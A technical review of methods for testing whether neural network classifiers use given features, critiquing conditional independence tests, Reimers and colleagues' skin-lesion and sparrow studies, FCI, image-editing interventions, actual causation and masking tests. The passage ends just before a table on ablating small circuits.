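Tests based on the covariance of residuals have a further weakness, which matters for XOR. Shah and Peters propose one such test, the generalised covariance measure, which works with any method of predicting X and P from the variables held fixed. But it estimates the conditional covariance averaged over all values of those variables, and they note that it can detect a dependence only if this average is not zero.

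Take P = X1 XOR X2, with fair and independent bits. Holding X2 fixed was supposed to reveal the effect of X1:

```
X2 = 0:   P = X1        covariance of X1 and P = +1/4
X2 = 1:   P = 1 − X1    covariance of X1 and P = −1/4
                        average                =  0
```

A researcher who holds the right partner fixed will still miss the interaction if the test averages over the partner's values. Partial correlation does not detect it either.

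Something similar can happen with the label alone. If the score rises with lesion size among melanomas and falls by the same amount among equally many harmless lesions, the pooled covariance is zero. Testing each class separately solves this. With a continuous conditioning variable, one can weight regions differently or, as He and colleagues do, multiply the covariance at one value by the covariance at a nearby value. The product of two negative covariances is positive, so negative regions no longer cancel positive ones.

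He and colleagues tried this on data in which the correlation between the residuals varies like a sine wave and averages to zero. The generalised covariance measure can't detect this dependence, but the paired version can if it uses a suitable definition of "close". However, when the predictions of X and P were poor, choosing the definition that gave the strongest result led to more false positives, because it tended to select definitions that picked up the prediction errors.

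### Two votes out of three

Since no single test suits all data, Penzel and colleagues ran cHSIC, RCoT and CMIknn, each with a threshold of 0.01, and counted a feature as used if at least two of the three detected it. They left out partial correlation and FCIT because neither is strictly a conditional independence test.

The vote protects against false positives. If each of the three tests gave a false positive 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least two would do so together about 3 times in 10,000. The real rate will be higher, because all three tests use the same images and an unusual sample can cause errors in more than one of them.

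The vote also makes weak effects harder to detect. If each test had a 30 per cent chance of detecting a feature and the tests were independent, a majority of them would detect it 22 per cent of the time. The vote will always miss a dependence that only one of the tests can detect.

With the threes and eights, CMIknn reported nearly all 20 features as used throughout training, while the other two tests agreed on fewer. Penzel and colleagues treat this as a failure of CMIknn and cite Shah and Peters's theorem, which does not apply here because the label has only two values. CMIknn may have failed for another reason, or it may have detected real dependences that the other tests missed. All 20 distances come from the same image, so many could easily be related to the score.

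Another of their experiments suggests how much the vote can miss. Each input was a list of 100 numbers, and only the first and last determined the label. At the start of training, the vote classified 26 of the 100 inputs as used. A network with nearly random weights responds at least slightly to every input, so the vote missed about 74 used features. "Not used" can therefore simply mean that the effect was too small to detect with 1,000 examples. By the end of training, the vote classified only the two inputs that determined the label as used, which is a good result for someone who wants to know what the network relies on most.

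### What 120 sparrows can show

Reimers and colleagues had far fewer examples when they tested a classifier that distinguished white-crowned sparrows from white-throated sparrows in 2020. White-throated sparrows have white throat markings and yellow lores (the patches between the eye and the bill). The researchers measured the area and average hue of both markings in 120 photographs and ran RCoT with a threshold of 0.05.

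| Marking | p-value for area | p-value for colour |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow lores | 0.406 | 0.446 |
| White throat markings | 0.404 | 0.330 |

They concluded that neither the size nor the colour of the markings was relevant to the classifier. This didn't surprise them, because research on adversarial examples (images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them) shows that networks often use features people find hard to interpret.

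The data do not support such a strong conclusion. A p-value of 0.4 is unremarkable if the feature and the score are independent, because every value between 0 and 1 is then equally likely. It is also unremarkable if the feature has a modest effect and the sample is small. The table below shows the chance that a test of linear correlation, with the same threshold, would detect effects of various sizes. The last column is for a single species, assuming 60 photographs per species.

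| Correlation between feature and score within a species | Chance of detection, 120 images | Chance of detection, 60 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 0.2 | 59 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 0.3 | 92 per cent | 65 per cent |
| 0.4 | over 99 per cent | 89 per cent |

With 120 images, a correlation test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.25. RCoT tests for many kinds of relation at once, so it would probably need a somewhat stronger linear effect to have the same chance. If a correlation test on 120 images gave p = 0.33, the measured correlation would be about 0.09 or −0.09. If it was positive, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −0.09 to 0.27, so the feature might have no effect or might explain 7 per cent of the variation in the score within each species. Claiming that the effect is negligible would require an equivalence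 test.

The column for 60 images applies to the yellow lores, because white-crowned sparrows don't have any. Fixing the species also fixes whether yellow lores are present, so the test can't show whether the classifier uses their presence. It can only show whether the output varies with their size or shade among the white-throated sparrows. A classifier that checked for a yellow patch of any size could be using the same feature as a birdwatcher and still appear to ignore it.

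Perfect prediction may also have contributed. The researchers used all the photographs of the two species in a collection on which the classifier had been fine-tuned. If some of the 120 photographs were training images, the classifier's output on them was probably very close to the label, leaving little variation to detect.

The same paper reports that a skin-lesion classifier uses the symmetry of a lesion's shape in its score for seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth (p = 0.022), but not in its score for melanoma (p = 0.632). One p-value below the threshold and one above it don't show that symmetry affects the two scores differently. Reimers warns in the thesis against using p-values to decide which of two variables is "more dependent", and the same caution applies here.

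### Eighty classes at once

Running many tests creates the opposite risk, that chance alone will make some unused features look used. In their study of everyday photographs, Reimers and colleagues ran 960 tests. If the classifiers used none of the features, a threshold of 0.05 would give about 48 false positives. The threshold of 0.001 reduces this to about one.

One false positive hardly matters to the larger counts, but it could explain why the left or right half of the image seemed relevant to only one class, the computer mouse. Chance is a less likely explanation because both classifiers singled out the mouse, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both were given the same photographs.

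A common way to limit such errors is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive among 80 tests below 5 per cent, each test needs a threshold of about 0.0006. No feature could pass a shuffle test with only 1,000 shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.001.

A stricter threshold also produces more false negatives, particularly in rare classes. Suppose the correlation between an object's area and the classifier's score is 0.2 in every class, and the test uses the images that contain the object. With the average of 1,267 images and a threshold of 0.001, a correlation test would almost certainly detect this correlation. With 75 images, which is more than there are for toasters or hairdryers, the chance would be about 6 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detection with 75 images, the correlation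 would have to be about 0.45, compared with 0.12 for an average class.

The number of classes in which a feature passes the test therefore depends on both the classifier and the number of photographs. If ML-GCN used area in all 80 classes and each test had a 91 per cent chance of detecting this, we would expect about seven misses, which is the number Reimers and colleagues found.

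## Shared causes and overlapping features: unused features that look used

XOR, cancellation and small samples can hide a feature that a network uses. The opposite error needs nothing more unusual than two correlated features. Take X1 and X2 from the melanoma example, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.5 within each class, but let the classifier output X2 alone:

```
P = X2
cov(X1, P) = cov(X1, X2) = 0.5
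```

Changing X1 in a photograph and leaving X2 alone never changes this score. But among melanomas, photographs with a higher X1 have higher scores on average, so the label-conditioned test indicates that the classifier uses X1. With 30 photographs of one class and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of this false positive is already about 80 per cent.

More data makes this error more likely, because the unused feature and the score really are statistically dependent. With 10,000 photographs and a significance threshold of 0.01, a correlation of only 0.034 between them gives an 80 per cent chance of a false positive.

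In the graph behind the test, only the label links X to the remaining features, X̄. This assumption excludes the present case. If the lighting affects both X1 and X2, it creates another path, X1 ← lighting → X2 → P, which fixing the label does not block.

### Whether a definition can rule out a shared cause

Reimers argues in the thesis that X and X̄ have no hidden common cause. Calculating the features in X̄ does not involve X, so changing X in an image does not automatically change them. The label determines the distribution an image comes from, and Reimers treats everything else about the image as random.

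The first point rules out an arrow between X and X̄, but they can still have a common cause, as the red and green values of a pixel do. The second point doesn't rule one out either, because a single random event, such as the choice of lamp, can affect many features of the same photograph.

One could instead define X̄ as the features that are independent of X given the label, as the 2019 paper does. Then X2 is in neither X̄ nor X, so the graph can't represent a network that uses it. The network may still use X2, because the definition of X̄ doesn't affect which features the network uses.

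This definition also has a logical gap. Suppose an input contains two fair, independent bits, X and Z. Z and X XOR Z are each independent of X, so both belong to X̄, but together they determine X. The graph requires X̄ as a whole to be independent of X given the label, while the definition only requires each feature in X̄ to be independent of X on its own.

### Height and volume

Reimers concedes that many meaningful features carry information about each other, so they are not "orthogonal" in the thesis's sense. An object of a given height can have any volume, but in almost any collection, taller objects tend to have more volume. If a network uses volume but not height, the test will still indicate that it uses height.

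Reimers suggests that this may be what we want, because making an object taller usually increases its volume and so changes the prediction. That argument is reasonable if "taller" means stretching the object. It does not apply to X1 and X2, because changing X1 leaves X2 unchanged.

Reimers also expects few such false positives with high-dimensional inputs like photographs, because they have many independent features. But photographs have many features related to height too, and the network needs to use only one of them for the test to give a false positive.

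The thesis offers a better remedy: test height minus its expected value given volume, h − E(h | v). This feature measures how much taller an object is than the average object of its volume. For the correlated features at the start of this section, the corresponding feature is X1 − 0.5·X2. Its covariance with X2 is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the false positive disappears. Its covariance with X1 is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the test can still detect a classifier that outputs X1.

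Reimers notes that the remedy works only if height and volume are related in the same way in every class. Suppose that height is v plus noise in one class and 2v plus noise in the other, where v is the difference from the average volume, and that the classes are equally common and have the same spread of volumes. The expected height over both classes is then 1.5v. Subtracting it leaves −0.5v plus noise in the first class and 0.5v plus noise in the second, so a test within either class would again indicate that a network outputting volume uses height.

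Estimating the expected height separately for each class solves this problem. But if heights vary more among large objects than among small ones, the size of the difference between actual and expected height still depends on volume, and a test for non-linear relations can detect this. Holding volume fixed along with the label avoids both problems. All of these methods require the researcher to suspect that volume matters and to measure it.

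### Features that contain one another

Equivalent features, such as x and x³, always change together, so no experiment could separate them. Features that merely coincide in a dataset are not equivalent, because inputs from outside the dataset could separate them. If every round lesion in a collection of photographs were also dark, no test on those photographs could separate roundness from darkness, but a test on a photograph of a round, pale lesion could.

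One feature can also contain another. Reimers and colleagues say that if a network uses x, the test should also identify the pair (x, y) as relevant, because the pair contains x. This is logical, but it means we learn little from a positive result for a feature that contains many others. For instance, every image classifier uses the feature that consists of the whole photograph.

Larger lesions tend to have longer borders, so the length of a lesion's border contains information about its area. In the 2021 skin-lesion study, Reimers and colleagues therefore measured border irregularity as 4πA/p², where A is the area and p is the length of the border. This value depends only on shape, so it is 1 for any circle and 0.79 for any square. They say that it contains no information about the area, but it may still be correlated with area in the data, since lesions could become more irregular as they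 grow.

### What fixing the label leaves open

Even when the diagnosis is the only common cause, holding the recorded label fixed may not block the path through the diagnosis. The classifier from the start of the report, which uses only the border, flags 90 per cent of melanomas and 10 per cent of harmless lesions. Melanoma affects 30 per cent of the older patients and 10 per cent of the younger ones. Suppose 10 per cent of the recorded diagnoses are wrong, at random.

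Among patients recorded as having melanoma, 79 per cent of the older ones really have it, but only 50 per cent of the younger ones do. Melanoma is rarer in younger patients, so errors make up a larger share of their positive labels. As a result, the classifier flags 74 per cent of the older patients in this group and 50 per cent of the younger ones, and the test wrongly indicates that the classifier uses age.

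Labels can also be correct but too coarse. Suppose "harmless" covers moles and seborrhoeic keratoses, and keratoses make up half of the harmless lesions in older patients and a tenth of those in younger patients. Suppose also that a classifier responds only to a rough surface, which is found on 90 per cent of keratoses and 10 per cent of moles. It will respond to 50 per cent of the harmless lesions in older patients and 18 per cent of those in younger patients, so age will again look used.

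The way people assemble a dataset can also create dependence. Reimers gives the example of doctors who draw a scale next to a lesion when they suspect cancer, to measure its growth later. Their suspicion depends on how the lesion looks, so harmless lesions with irregular borders will have scales more often than other harmless lesions. A classifier that uses only the border will then appear to use the scale. The thesis's proof about removing bias avoids this problem by assuming the label is an exact multiple of the medical signal, but a yes-or-no diagnosis is not such a multiple.

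Selection can link features that are unrelated among patients in general. Suppose half the harmless lesions in each age group have irregular borders, but doctors photograph a harmless lesion only if the patient is older or the border is irregular. In the collection, all the harmless lesions from younger patients then have irregular borders, compared with half of those from older patients. Being photographed is a collider because age and border shape both affect it, and the collection holds it fixed by including only photographed lesions.

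### Twenty-three skin-lesion classifiers

The 2021 study is the most thorough application of the test, and these problems affect how we should read it. Reimers and colleagues trained 23 classifiers based on two prize-winning designs. Fifteen classifiers follow a design that makes altered copies of each photograph, classifies every copy and combines the results. Nine of the fifteen detect melanoma and six detect seborrhoeic keratosis. The other eight classifiers are the outputs of a single ensemble of five networks, which has one output for each of eight diagnoses.

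Most of the tests used HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 photographs with outlines of the lesions and the patients' age and sex. The features fall into three groups:

- **Features expected to be irrelevant.** These are the lesion's orientation, its symmetry about a randomly chosen axis, the image's number in the archive, and the digit that a classifier of handwritten digits sees in the lesion's outline.
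- **Features from the ABCD rule**, which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. They are asymmetry, border, colour (how many of six named colours appear) and dermoscopic structures, such as pigment networks and streaks.
- **Features that the classifiers should ignore.** These are age, sex, skin colour and the large coloured patches that appear next to the lesion in some photographs.

The researchers ran partial correlation, FCIT and HSIC (a relative of cHSIC) with a threshold of 0.01, and counted a feature as used if at least two of the three tests detected it. The table gives the number of classifiers for which this happened.

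| Feature | Melanoma (9) | Keratosis (6) | Ensemble (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetry about a random axis | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Image number | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Digit seen in the outline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Colour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

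(These counts follow the study's results for individual classifiers. Its text gives slightly different figures for random symmetry and dermoscopic structures.)

The asymmetry and border results make medical sense, because the ABCD rule is meant for melanoma, not keratosis. But the asymmetry result reverses the same group's 2020 finding, in which the test detected the use of symmetry for keratosis but not for melanoma. The two studies used different photographs and statistical tests. The newer result deserves more weight because it is consistent across all 15 classifiers of the first design.

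In total, 20 of the 23 classifiers appeared to use age and 22 appeared to use the coloured patches. The thesis extends the study to 32 classifiers, of which 29 appear to use age and 29 appear to use the patches. In the ensemble, the number of outputs that appear to use the patches falls from eight to five, because HSIC no longer detects the patches in three cases. The researchers ran HSIC on a random 1,000 images, so the choice of images may explain the change.

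The thesis also adds a fourth group of features that measure colour in other ways, because dermatologists consider colour important and few classifiers seemed to use it.

| Measure of colour | Classifiers out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Number of six named colours present | 7 |
| The same, with wider ranges for each colour | 20 |
| Variance of the hue | 3 |
| Variety of colour, including brightness and saturation | 24 |

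In 2021, Reimers and colleagues suggested that neural networks might prefer shape to colour. The results in the thesis make this explanation doubtful because they depend so heavily on the measure. The last measure also overlaps with contrast and lighting, which could explain some of its 24 positive results.

### What the irrelevant features can validate

Reimers and colleagues included the irrelevant features to check that the method produces few false positives, and they conclude that its positive results for other features are meaningful. Only three of the 92 combinations of irrelevant feature and classifier came out positive, so the statistical tests rarely detect dependence where there is none.

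But the false positives in this section come from real dependence. Checking for them requires a feature that the network cannot use but that is related, within each class, to features it does use. The lesion's orientation is probably unrelated to anything that matters to a classifier, so it would pass whether or not shared causes are a problem for age.

The image number is a much better check on the three statistical tests, and they fail it. The number is not in the photograph, so the network cannot use it, and renumbering the archive would not change any prediction. Yet all three tests detected it in the ensemble's melanoma score, and two detected it in the score for ordinary moles. This is probably because images from the same source have consecutive numbers and may also share a camera, lighting or type of patient. The source would then be a common cause of the number and of features that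 the network uses.

Symmetry about a random axis is also informative because it overlaps with asymmetry. For example, a perfectly round lesion is symmetric about every axis. In the thesis, HSIC detected random symmetry in seven of the twelve melanoma classifiers, all of which appeared to use asymmetry. It detected random symmetry in none of the twelve keratosis classifiers, none of which appeared to use asymmetry. One would expect this pattern if the dependence came from the overlap.

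Age, like the image number, comes from the records that accompany the photographs. A network could estimate it from the skin, but older patients' lesions may also differ in size, type or source. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The coloured patches have a similar problem. For this feature, the researchers used the first 10,000 images in the archive, more than 9,000 of which came from a study of moles in children. Many of these images contain patches, and every image with a patch shows a harmless lesion. Among harmless lesions, patches are therefore correlated with young skin and with whatever equipment that study used. The classifiers may well use the patches, since another group's saliency maps also highlighted them, but the dependence alone does not show that they do.

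Skin colour is the most ambiguous of these features. The researchers measured it from a ten-by-ten-pixel square in the top left corner of the image, so a brighter lamp would also change the measured value.

### Information flow

In 2022, Penzel and colleagues wrote that the method cannot detect whether changing a feature would change the prediction, but that it can determine whether there is "any information flow" between the feature and the prediction. This is more cautious than the 2020 paper's claim that a dependence between X and P given the label shows that X causes P.

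The cautious version corresponds to the second meaning of "uses" at the start of this report, with the label held fixed. On this reading, the result for the image number is correct, because the score does carry information about where the image came from. The result for X1 when the classifier outputs X2 is also correct. This reading makes the method easier to defend but weakens the study's conclusions. A doctor who knows that a score carries information about age beyond the diagnosis still can't tell whether the same lesion would get a different score on an older patient.

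### A method that allows for hidden common causes

In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) assume that hidden common causes are unavoidable. A network computes its output from pixels, but people want explanations in terms of features such as fluid in the lung, and nobody can be sure they have listed every feature that matters.

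Their method applies an existing search algorithm called FCI (fast causal inference) to the listed features and the prediction. FCI starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent when some set of the others, possibly empty, is held fixed. It then works out what it can about the direction of the remaining links, given that the prediction cannot cause the features. A link between a feature Z and the prediction P can end up in one of three forms:

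- **Z → P** means that Z is a cause of the prediction, directly or through other variables.
- **Z ↔ P** means that Z is not a cause, but that Z and P share a hidden cause.
- **Z ∘→ P** means that Z may be a cause, but that the algorithm cannot rule out a hidden common cause.

A simulation shows how observation alone can sometimes establish that a classifier doesn't use a feature. Sani and colleagues generated images that could contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, a circle and a triangle. They built a classifier that used only the two bars. A horizontal bar made a triangle more likely, from 12 to 55 per cent in images without a circle. A circle also made a triangle more likely, but was unrelated to the bars. They then left the horizontal bar out of the list of features, as someone who hadn't thought of it might.

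The label-conditioned test would wrongly indicate that the classifier uses the triangle. The simulation's probabilities imply that, among images with the label 1, a horizontal bar appears in 91 per cent of those with a triangle and 57 per cent of those without. The classifier's output is therefore statistically dependent on the triangle even with the label fixed.

FCI uses the circle to correctly rule out the triangle as a cause of the prediction. Circles make triangles more likely, so if triangles affected the prediction, circles would too. But circles and the prediction are independent, so the dependence between triangles and the prediction must come from something missing from the list. FCI returned triangle ↔ prediction, and correctly identified the vertical bar as a possible cause.

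Such a third variable is not always available. Given only X1 and the output P of the classifier that uses X2, FCI would return X1 ∘→ P, which is less informative than the label-conditioned test's answer but not wrong. If X2 were also included, FCI would remove the link between X1 and P, because the two are independent once X2 is fixed.

Sani and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier of nine groups of birds, using 26 features, and to a pneumonia classifier, using seven findings from radiologists' reports. They repeated the search on resampled data and counted how often each feature came out as a cause (→) or possible cause (∘→). The features counted most often were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape for the birds, and collapsed lung tissue, infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) and fluid around the lung for pneumonia. These are plausible, but because the count includes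 possible causes, a high count does not rule out a hidden common cause.

The pneumonia experiment also has a selection problem. The radiologist had reported no findings in the 120 comparison images, so the presence of any of the seven features guaranteed that an image was a pneumonia case. A classifier that recognised pneumonia without using these features would still give outputs correlated with them. FCI can represent selection in its graphs, but Sani and colleagues leave this out.

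They also assume that no listed feature determines another, which excludes equivalent features and some of those that contain one another. They assume faithfulness too, and FCI relies on it more heavily than the label-conditioned test does, because FCI removes a link after finding a single independence. If a network computed the XOR of two fair, independent bits, FCI would remove the links from both bits to the prediction before holding anything fixed.

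## Changing the feature or the network instead of observing it

XOR, cancellation, perfect predictions and correlated features all mislead a researcher who only observes which values occur together. The researcher can instead change the feature and run the network again. A trained classifier's output normally involves no randomness, so if changing only the feature changes the output for even one photograph, the classifier uses that feature. This conclusion doesn't require the faithfulness assumption.

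### Average effects and individual effects

Changing the feature doesn't help if the researcher then averages the results in the wrong way. Take P = X1 XOR X2 with fair bits again, and set X1 to 1 instead of 0:

```
X2 = 0:   output goes from 0 to 1     change = +1
X2 = 1:   output goes from 1 to 0     change = −1

average change = 0        average size of change = 1
```

The causal concept effect, which Yash Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2019, is an average of this kind. For a feature with two values, it is

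CaCE = E[F(I) | do(X = 1)] − E[F(I) | do(X = 0)],

where F(I) is the classifier's output for input I, E is an average over inputs, and "do" means that someone has set the feature to that value. For the XOR this gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If X2 is 1 with probability q, it gives 1 − 2q, which is the same gap that observation shows.

Taking the absolute value of each change before averaging solves the problem, because the result is then 1 for any q. Penzel and Denzler use such a measure. For a two-valued feature, their score for one image is |F(I₀) − F(I₁)|, where I₀ and I₁ are the two versions of the image. They relate it to the causal concept effect by assuming that F(I₀) is greater than F(I₁). If that holds for every image, the two measures differ only in sign, but with XOR it holds for only half the inputs.

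The table compares the approaches on examples from earlier sections. The last two columns show the effect of changing only the feature.

| Classifier and feature | Observation with the label fixed | Average change | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of fair bits, label follows the XOR; set X1 to 1 instead of 0 | no dependence | 0 | 1 |
| X1 − 2·X2, correlation 0.5; raise X1 by 1 | no dependence | 1 | 1 |
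| X2 alone, correlated with X1; raise X1 by 1 | dependence | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect classifier with a threshold of 0.5; set the border score to 0.6 instead of 0.4 | no dependence | 1 | 1 |

Only the test in the last column gives the right answer in every row. It can still miss a used feature if the researcher tries too few inputs or the wrong changes. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only when ten fair, independent bits are all 1. Flipping the first bit changes the output only when the other nine are 1, which happens in one input out of 512. A researcher who flips it in 100 random inputs has an 18 per cent chance of seeing any change. An example of a wrong change is widening a lesion from 10 to 20 mm, which has no effect on the classifier with the 30 mm threshold.

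### Editing a photograph step by step

Flipping a bit is easy, but darkening the fur of a dog in a photograph is not. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, the preprint of their 2026 paper, do this with image-editing models that follow written instructions. Such a model builds an image by repeatedly predicting which noise to remove. At each step it makes one prediction with the instruction and one without, and combines them:

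prediction = without + s × (with − without)

A larger guidance scale s makes the result follow the instruction more closely. The researchers raise s in small steps to turn one photograph into a series with gradually darker fur, then run the classifier on every image.

Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average size of the change in output from one step to the next. A score of 0.01 means the output moves by about one percentage point per step. Because the score counts rises and falls alike, it also detects an effect that reverses along the way. Penzel and Denzler give the example of an age classifier and a young person whose hair changes from brown to grey to white. The predicted age might rise with the grey hair and fall with the white, since some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown with white would then show no effect. They make the same point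 about a drug that helps at a moderate dose but not at a very high one.

A permutation test shuffles the outputs along the series 10,000 times, recalculates the score each time, and checks whether the original score is unusual among the shuffled ones, with a threshold of 0.01. For a smooth trend, the original score is unusually low. If five outputs rise from 0.1 to 0.5 in equal steps, the average step is 0.1, while shuffling them gives an average step of about 0.2. The test therefore detects orderly changes in the output, which may be very small.

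For the main experiment, the researchers trained three classifiers to tell cats from dogs. One learned from ordinary photographs, one only from dark cats and light dogs, and one only from dark dogs and light cats. The second classifier correctly classified 94 per cent of test images with the same bias, but only 46 per cent of those with the opposite bias. The researchers then darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog and, separately, the background.

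| Training photographs | Fur colour score | Prediction flipped | Background score | Prediction flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 | no |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 | no |
| Dark dogs, light cats | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 | no |

All six scores were statistically significant, including the one of 0.00006, so significance is almost no help here in judging whether a feature matters. The flips are more informative, because only the biased models changed their answer when the fur changed, which distinguishes them from the unbiased one.

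The fur colour scores hardly distinguish the models. The guidance scale ran from 1.05 to 14.7 in 91 steps of 0.15. Over the series, a score of 0.0110 adds up to a total movement of about 1, the full range of the output. A score of 0.0099 adds up to about 0.9, but that model's output stayed on the "dog" side of 0.5 throughout. It can't have moved 0.9 in one direction, so it presumably went up and down as the editing model redrew the dog. A large score can come from these fluctuations as well as from a steady dependence on fur colour.

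Averages over many photographs separate the models better. When Penzel and Denzler darkened the light-furred cats in the test set, the average scores were 0.0010 for the unbiased model and 0.0025 and 0.0041 for the biased ones. The unbiased model still responds to fur colour, so it uses the feature in the sense defined at the start, although less than the biased models do.

A test result also applies only to the weights tested. In another experiment, Penzel and Denzler trained eight kinds of network to tell young faces from old ones. After every pass through the training data, they measured how much grey hair affected each network's output for one photograph. For some networks, this effect rose and fell sharply even late in training. In the example they examined most closely, the network classified the original photograph correctly throughout.

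### Edits that change more than one thing

An editing model learns from images in which features occur together, so when it is used to darken a dog's fur, it might also change the eyes, the shadows or the apparent breed. If the classifier's output then changes, any of these changes could be the cause. Correlated features can therefore produce a false positive here too, but the correlation now comes from the editing model.

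Penzel and Denzler acknowledge the problem and recommend looking at the edited images. Being able to do this is an advantage over editing a network's internal activations. They show two photographs, one of a cat and one of a dog, in which the attempt to edit the background failed. The ten images in which they had checked the fur edits by eye generally gave higher scores than the average over all images, as one would expect if some of the unchecked edits had failed to change the fur.

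A simpler edit leaves less room for such errors. To find out whether skin-lesion classifiers use the coloured patches, researchers cut patches out of real images and blended them into photographs of ten melanomas, using five patches for each. Some classifiers were trained on a collection in which half of the harmless moles had patches, and others on photographs without patches.

| Network design | Score, trained without patches | Score, trained with patches |
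|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 |

This is much better evidence than the dependence that Reimers and colleagues found in 2021, because the lesion stays the same and only the patch changes. The networks trained without patches are a control, since they should also have reacted if the classifiers were reacting to the edges of a pasted object rather than to the patch. The same method could test whether the 23 classifiers in the earlier study used the patches, which this experiment doesn't show.

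Even a perfect edit can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, such as the record of a 20-year-old with the blood pressure of an 80-year-old. If the edit changes the classifier's answer, that still shows that the classifier uses age. But training did little to determine how the classifier responds to such records, and the result may not matter for any real patient.

Researchers can avoid artificial images by photographing real objects. Penzel and Denzler photographed three toy animals on a turntable and found that CLIP, an image-and-text model, recognised them best from the side. The toys stayed the same, but turning them also changed which parts the camera could see, so orientation may matter only because it hides the trunk or the tail.

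Editing a network's activations would avoid having to create a new image, but Penzel and Denzler reject this approach for two reasons. First, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and people can't tell what changed by looking at the edited activations. Second, if a network has learned nothing about a feature, two inputs that differ only in that feature can produce identical activations, which leaves nothing to edit.

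### When one input changes another

In a patient's record or a loan application, changing one entry would often change others in real life. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, take this into account. They use a definition of actual causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which concerns why one particular outcome occurred. A set of features is an actual cause of a prediction if three conditions hold:

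- The features have the values in question and the prediction occurred.
- Changing the features would change the prediction, possibly while holding some other features at their actual values.
- No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

The features held fixed are called the contingency. Fixing them prevents a second route from hiding the effect of the first, as blood pressure hid the effect of age in the risk score.

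In one example, a network gives a loan applicant a default risk of 0.66, and the bank treats anything from 0.5 upwards as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. Changing the expenses lowers the risk to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause of the high-risk rating. Removing the negative cashflow doesn't bring the risk below 0.5, because in this applicant's causal model the removal also creates unsecured exposure. Removing it while holding the exposure at "none" does make the applicant low risk. Negative cashflow is therefore also a cause, although an ordinary intervention would not reveal it.

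Strobel and colleagues compared this approach with one that treats the inputs as independent, using artificial causal models and networks trained on them. The method that ignored the dependencies found 59 per cent more causes, but only 33 per cent of the true minimal ones. Of all the causes it found, 74.3 per cent did cause the prediction but contained more features than necessary. For example, if changing the expenses also changes the cashflow, altering the expenses may be enough to change the prediction, but a method that ignores the link has to alter both.

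They also studied a network that selects US households for checks on their food assistance payments. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median number of causes per household from 23 to 50, and 14.9 per cent of the causes found this way were spurious under the causal model.

Despite these results, finding out which inputs a network's function uses still requires changing each input while holding all the others fixed. If a network reads only the cashflow, changing the applicant's expenses could change its decision, because the expenses affect the cashflow, but the network doesn't use the expenses. The causal model instead helps to show what the applicant could have done differently.

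The method also needs a correct causal model, which Strobel and colleagues assume someone provides. It works with yes-or-no features. It found every minimal cause within three minutes for models of up to 28 variables, but it is far from being able to handle photographs.

### Masking a feature and measuring the error

AICO (short for "add-in covariates") is a recent significance test based on changing features. For each test example, Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, replace the feature with a neutral value. For a continuous feature this is the mean in the training data, and for a yes-or-no feature it is the opposite value. They then calculate

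effect = error with the feature masked − error with the true value,

where the error measures how far the prediction is from the true label. A sign test checks whether the median effect is positive, meaning that masking makes the prediction worse in more than half of the examples.

This detects an XOR, because flipping X1 makes every prediction wrong when the network and the labels both follow X1 XOR X2. Giesecke and colleagues also tested an interaction between continuous features. They generated data with 19 features, two of which, x4 and x5, affected the outcome only through the term 2·x4·x5. Both had a mean of zero, so neither had an average effect of its own. The test detected both in all ten repetitions and never flagged any of the seven irrelevant features. Each repetition used half a million test examples.

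The result depends on whether the other features are masked too. In a second version of the test, Giesecke and colleagues mask all the features and then restore only the one under test. This version was less likely to detect x4 and x5, which makes sense because restoring x4 while x5 is still masked at zero leaves the term 2·x4·x5 at zero.

The second version fails on the XOR. Reversing both bits leaves X1 XOR X2 unchanged, so the prediction with both bits masked is still right. Restoring only X1 makes the prediction wrong, so the test indicates that X1 contributes nothing. Giesecke and colleagues recommend the first version when features interact.

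Even the first version measures whether the feature makes predictions more accurate, which isn't quite the same as whether the network uses it. It will miss a feature that the network uses but that makes its predictions less accurate. The median can also hide a feature that matters for a minority of inputs. Suppose the network and the labels both follow X1 AND X2, and X2 = 1 in 40 per cent of cases. Masking X1 causes an error in those cases and has no effect in the others, so the median effect is zero, although the average size of the change is 0.4.

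### Removing parts of a network

Researchers also intervene inside networks to find out which parts produce an output. They may set a part's activation to zero (a form of ablation) or replace it with the activation from a different input (patching). If the output changes, the part matters. As with features, an unchanged output is harder to interpret.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it breaks. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

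The table shows how removing a part, by setting it to zero, changes the output of four small circuits. Each circuit has two parts, A and B.

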